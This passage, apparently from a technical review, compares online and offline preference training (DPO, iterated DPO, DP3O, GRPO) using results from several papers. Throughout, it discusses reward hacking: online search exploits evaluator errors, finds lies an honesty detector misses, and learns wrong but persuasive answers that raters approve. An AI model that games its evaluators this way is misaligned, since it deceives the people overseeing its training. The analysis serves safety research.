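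That doesn't explain why online training does better at tasks like summarization, where a reward model can nearly always rank one response above another. This is puzzling because a reward model trained on a set of preference pairs contains no information about people's preferences that wasn't in the pairs. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that, under idealized assumptions, fitting a reward model and then optimizing it online produces the same language model as fitting the preferences directly. The main assumptions are that the reward model and the language model can represent the same scores and that training finds the optimum.

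In practice, Swamy and colleagues found that online training beat offline training by 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate on summaries of Reddit posts, and the gap stayed about the same when they varied the amount of preference data. Both methods used the DPO loss, the same human preferences and the same starting model. For the version they call online, they sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst. Because they sampled everything before training began, this is closer to a round of iterated offline training. Applying the procedure to a model already trained with offline DPO improved it further, without any new human labels.

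Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for online training's advantage over offline training. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from more samples. The advantage persisted when all the original pairs came from a single model, which suggests that reward models don't just make better use of varied data. They also applied the same penalty for drift to both methods.

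The explanation they favour is a generation-verification gap, meaning that good responses are easier to recognize than to produce. They use a maze as an example. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the maze has 100 junctions with four exits each. A model that learns directly from preferences has to learn the right exit at every junction. There are 4¹⁰⁰ possible sets of directions, so singling one out can take 200 bits of information. A judge that already has a map of the walls only has to learn which junction is the goal, which takes fewer than seven bits. The model can then learn the directions by practising in the maze while the judge scores its attempts, with no further human labels.

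In the same way, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule that fits the preference pairs, and online training then searches only for models that do well by that rule. Offline DPO chooses among all the models that fit the pairs, including many that no simple rule would favour. The theory therefore predicts that online training should lose its advantage when judging an output is as hard as producing one.

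Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When summaries were limited to two words, the extra round improved the win rate by at most about one point. It also brought no improvement when summaries were scored by ROUGE-L, which measures how closely their wording matches a human-written summary. Predicting that score requires predicting the human-written summary, so judging a summary is no easier than writing one. Both results fit the theory, although an inaccurate reward model could also explain the second. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to be larger on tasks that require long-range planning, such as those given to AI agents.

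A simple judge makes online training's search easier even when the judge is wrong, so it also makes exploitation easier. If the simplest rule that fits the labels mostly rewards confidence or length, online training will search for the model that does best by that rule.

### How online training improves its own data

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, January 2026) gives a second theoretical reason why fresh samples help. In its analysis, coverage changes during training. The first batch of responses comes from the starting model, which rarely writes the best ones, so comparing them reveals little about the best responses. The updated model writes good responses more often, so the next batch is more informative.

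Let C measure how poorly the starting model covers the responses of the ideal one, so that a higher C means worse coverage. Let R limit how far the ideal model's parameters can be from the starting ones, and let ε be the acceptable error in the parameters. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of preference pairs needed is

offline: at least C/ε²

online: about the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε)

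In one of their worst-case examples, C is about e^R, or about 1,100 when R = 7. With ε = 0.1, offline training then needs at least 110,000 pairs, while online training needs about 4,900. Poor coverage multiplies the total number of pairs an offline learner needs to reach a given precision, but for an online learner it only increases the number needed in each of a few rounds. Online training still needs a first batch of around C pairs, so it can't fix a starting model that almost never writes anything good.

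The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a model whose log-probabilities are a linear function of fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. Neural networks don't satisfy the second assumption. Improved coverage also can't be the whole explanation in practice, because an offline learner gained little from Tang and colleagues' shuffled online data.

The most important assumption for safety is that the evaluator is exact. Kim and colleagues note that if it were not, the model would converge to the evaluator's preferences. Fast convergence would then be a disadvantage, because the model would learn the evaluator's mistakes from fewer labels.

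Kim and colleagues also show that well-chosen fixed data can replace many rounds of sampling. If half of each batch comes from a distribution designed in advance to make comparisons as informative as possible, two rounds are enough, and the starting model's coverage no longer matters. Computing that distribution requires going through every possible prompt, so developers can't yet use it directly for language models.

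### How much offline methods can recover

The strongest case for offline training on hard tasks comes from AI agents, where sampling is expensive. *OffSeeker* describes an 8-billion-parameter agent trained offline to answer difficult research questions by searching the web. When its developers also tried online training, 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees alone, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They estimate that training WebExplorer, an online-trained agent of the same size, took more than $2,900 in searches. OffSeeker did better than WebExplorer on three of six benchmarks and worse on the other three. It scored 51.5 to WebExplorer's 47.6 on GAIA, a test of general assistants, but 26.6 to WebExplorer's 31.8 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure information online.

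Most of OffSeeker's ability, however, came from imitation. Before DPO, it learned from 33,000 successful research sessions by stronger models. DPO then added 1.0 to 3.9 points, depending on the benchmark. Offline training worked well partly because other models had already found good strategies. A developer training the most capable model in the field has no stronger model to imitate, and a model that imitates others may also inherit their faults.

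The same paper lists results for agents before and after online training, and the gains vary widely. WebSailor-v2, with 30 billion parameters, rose from 28.3 to 44.1 on the Chinese BrowseComp and from 24.4 to 35.3 on the English one. DeepDive, with 9 billion, went from 15.7 to 15.1 and from 5.6 to 6.3, respectively. The two projects differed in much more than model size, so these results don't show why online training worked so much better for WebSailor-v2, but they do show that an agent can score much lower without it.

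Another way to improve offline training is to add a separate reward model without adding sampling. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained a reward model and a DPO model from the same starting model on the same pairs. The reward model picked the best and worst of several new responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. In another test, the DPO model could memorize randomly flipped labels but the reward model could not, which suggests DPO learns noise more easily. They conclude that a separate reward model accounts for much of the advantage of iterated training, which is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' explanation.

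Their method, DP3O, gives each pair in the fixed dataset a softer label. If p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the recorded winner is better, the new label is

α + (1 − α) · p

where α sets how much weight the original label keeps. With α = 0.5 and p = 0.7, for example, the label is 0.85. DPO would keep widening the gap between the two implicit rewards, but DP3O's loss on this pair is smallest at a gap of log(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7.

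Zhang and colleagues tested the method on dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used a "gold" reward model to provide the labels and, in some runs, randomly flipped a share of them. The same gold model then compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's and with the preferred responses in the dataset. The table gives the average of the two win rates.

| Method | Correct labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
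|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterated DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With correct labels, DP3O closed only about half the gap between DPO and iterated DPO, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as comparable to iterated DPO. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 0.92 for DPO and 2.67 for iterated DPO.

The results with 45% of labels flipped are more relevant to safety. Those labels were little better than random, so they produced a poor reward model. Iterated DPO relied on that model and got worse with every round, until its responses beat the starting model's only 17% of the time. Offline DPO learned from the same labels and stayed about level with the starting model, at 52%. This is a rare direct comparison of the two methods, and offline training was clearly safer. But the labels had to be very bad for that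 to happen, because iterated DPO still beat offline DPO when 30% of them were wrong.

Offline training on general preferences can also damage other skills. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama model on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, its accuracy on GSM8K's school math problems fell from 46.3% to 38.7% with DPO and to 43.3% with DP3O. Lanchantin and colleagues saw a similar loss in online training with a reward model, so this damage can occur with or without fresh samples.

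Fresh samples also aren't always the better data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM*, compared training on a model's own responses with training on existing ones from UltraFeedback, using the same preference model to label both. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval, Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved by 9.5 points when it trained on its own responses and 3.1 when it trained on the existing ones. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only, improved more on the existing responses (12.7 points) than on its own (5.6). Phi-2, a smaller model, got slightly worse on its own responses and barely changed on the existing ones.

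The best data for Zephyr also changed during training. After one round on existing responses, a second round added another 12.5 points when it used the model's own responses, but only 3.0 when it used existing ones. Sun and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model benefits most from varied responses in an early stage of training and needs high-quality ones in a later stage. The result also fits Kim and colleagues' condition on the first batch, since a weak model writes few good responses to choose from. Someone training a weak model may therefore lose nothing by starting offline, but will probably want fresh samples later, which would end the protection that fixed data gives.

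### Comparing the cost and the protection by task

Whether offline training is worth its cost depends on how much a search could improve the answers and how easily the model could fool the evaluator. Three kinds of task give quite different results:

| Task | Capability lost by staying offline | Exploitation avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, but a program can check the answers | large | little |
| Easy, with raters who are easily fooled | small | much |
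| Hard, and beyond the raters' competence | large | much |

Mathematics with known answers is the clearest example of the first kind. Offline DPO lost about half of the available improvement there, and a program that checks answers makes few mistakes for training to exploit. It does accept answers that are right by luck, but Rao and colleagues found that these appear in offline data too. Programming belongs in this group only if the tests are thorough, because online training can exploit tests that a program can pass without solving the problem.

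Cundy and Gleave's honesty experiment is close to the second kind. The model had the relevant facts in its prompt, so it didn't need to search to tell the truth, and searching mainly helped it find lies that the detector missed. Swamy and colleagues' results on two-word summaries also suggest that search adds little when the task is simple. But few chatbot requests are this easy, as offline DPO's large deficit on Arena-Hard shows.

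For all three kinds of task, offline training protects only against exploits that are rare or hard to learn from the labels. Xu and colleagues prove that any solution PPO reaches by exploiting a learned reward model also minimizes DPO's loss, so DPO's objective doesn't rule out other exploits.

The third kind includes judging a long research report, a large program or an argument in an unfamiliar field. Here a developer can't even measure what offline training costs. Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and that raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is then 60%. If training raises it to 70%, the model may have become correct 75% of the time while the raters judged as well as before:

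0.75 · 80% + 0.25 · 40% = 70%

Or it may still be correct only half the time, but have learned to write wrong answers that raters approve 60% of the time:

0.5 · 80% + 0.5 · 60% = 70%

The approval rate is the same whether a model's answers are correct or just persuasive. Wen and colleagues could tell the two apart only because they knew the right answers. Their control run, which rewarded true correctness, shows that real improvements were available to online training. Staying offline would have avoided the search for persuasive mistakes but also missed those improvements. If an online model then scored higher than an offline one with the same raters, a developer couldn't tell from the score which model was better.

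Better evaluators can move some tasks out of this group. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write a list of criteria for each request and another to judge responses against them. The scores can label pairs for DPO or guide GRPO. Breaking a judgement into parts may help raters and AI judges notice what they would otherwise miss. But in the main training stage, both models learn only from people's preferences between pairs of responses, so they can also learn the raters' mistakes.

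Repeated judging doesn't solve this problem. Jiang and colleagues show that comparing one judgement with the average of several, rather than with another single judgement, makes the score more likely to match the human preference. If the true score gap equals the random error in a single judgement, the match rate rises from 76% towards 84% as more judgements are averaged. But if people prefer the wrong answer, the same averaging makes the evaluator favour that answer more consistently.

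A developer can train a model online on tasks where a program can check the answers and offline on tasks where people have to judge them. This would keep much of the benefit of search while giving the model less opportunity to exploit human raters' errors. Some of the improvement from online training may also carry over to tasks that people judge. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model online only on mathematics, its Arena-Hard score rose from 27.8 to 34.9, nearly a third of the improvement from training online on ordinary requests. But they suggest that such benchmarks include mathematics and programming questions, so the increase may be weak evidence about tasks that no program can check.
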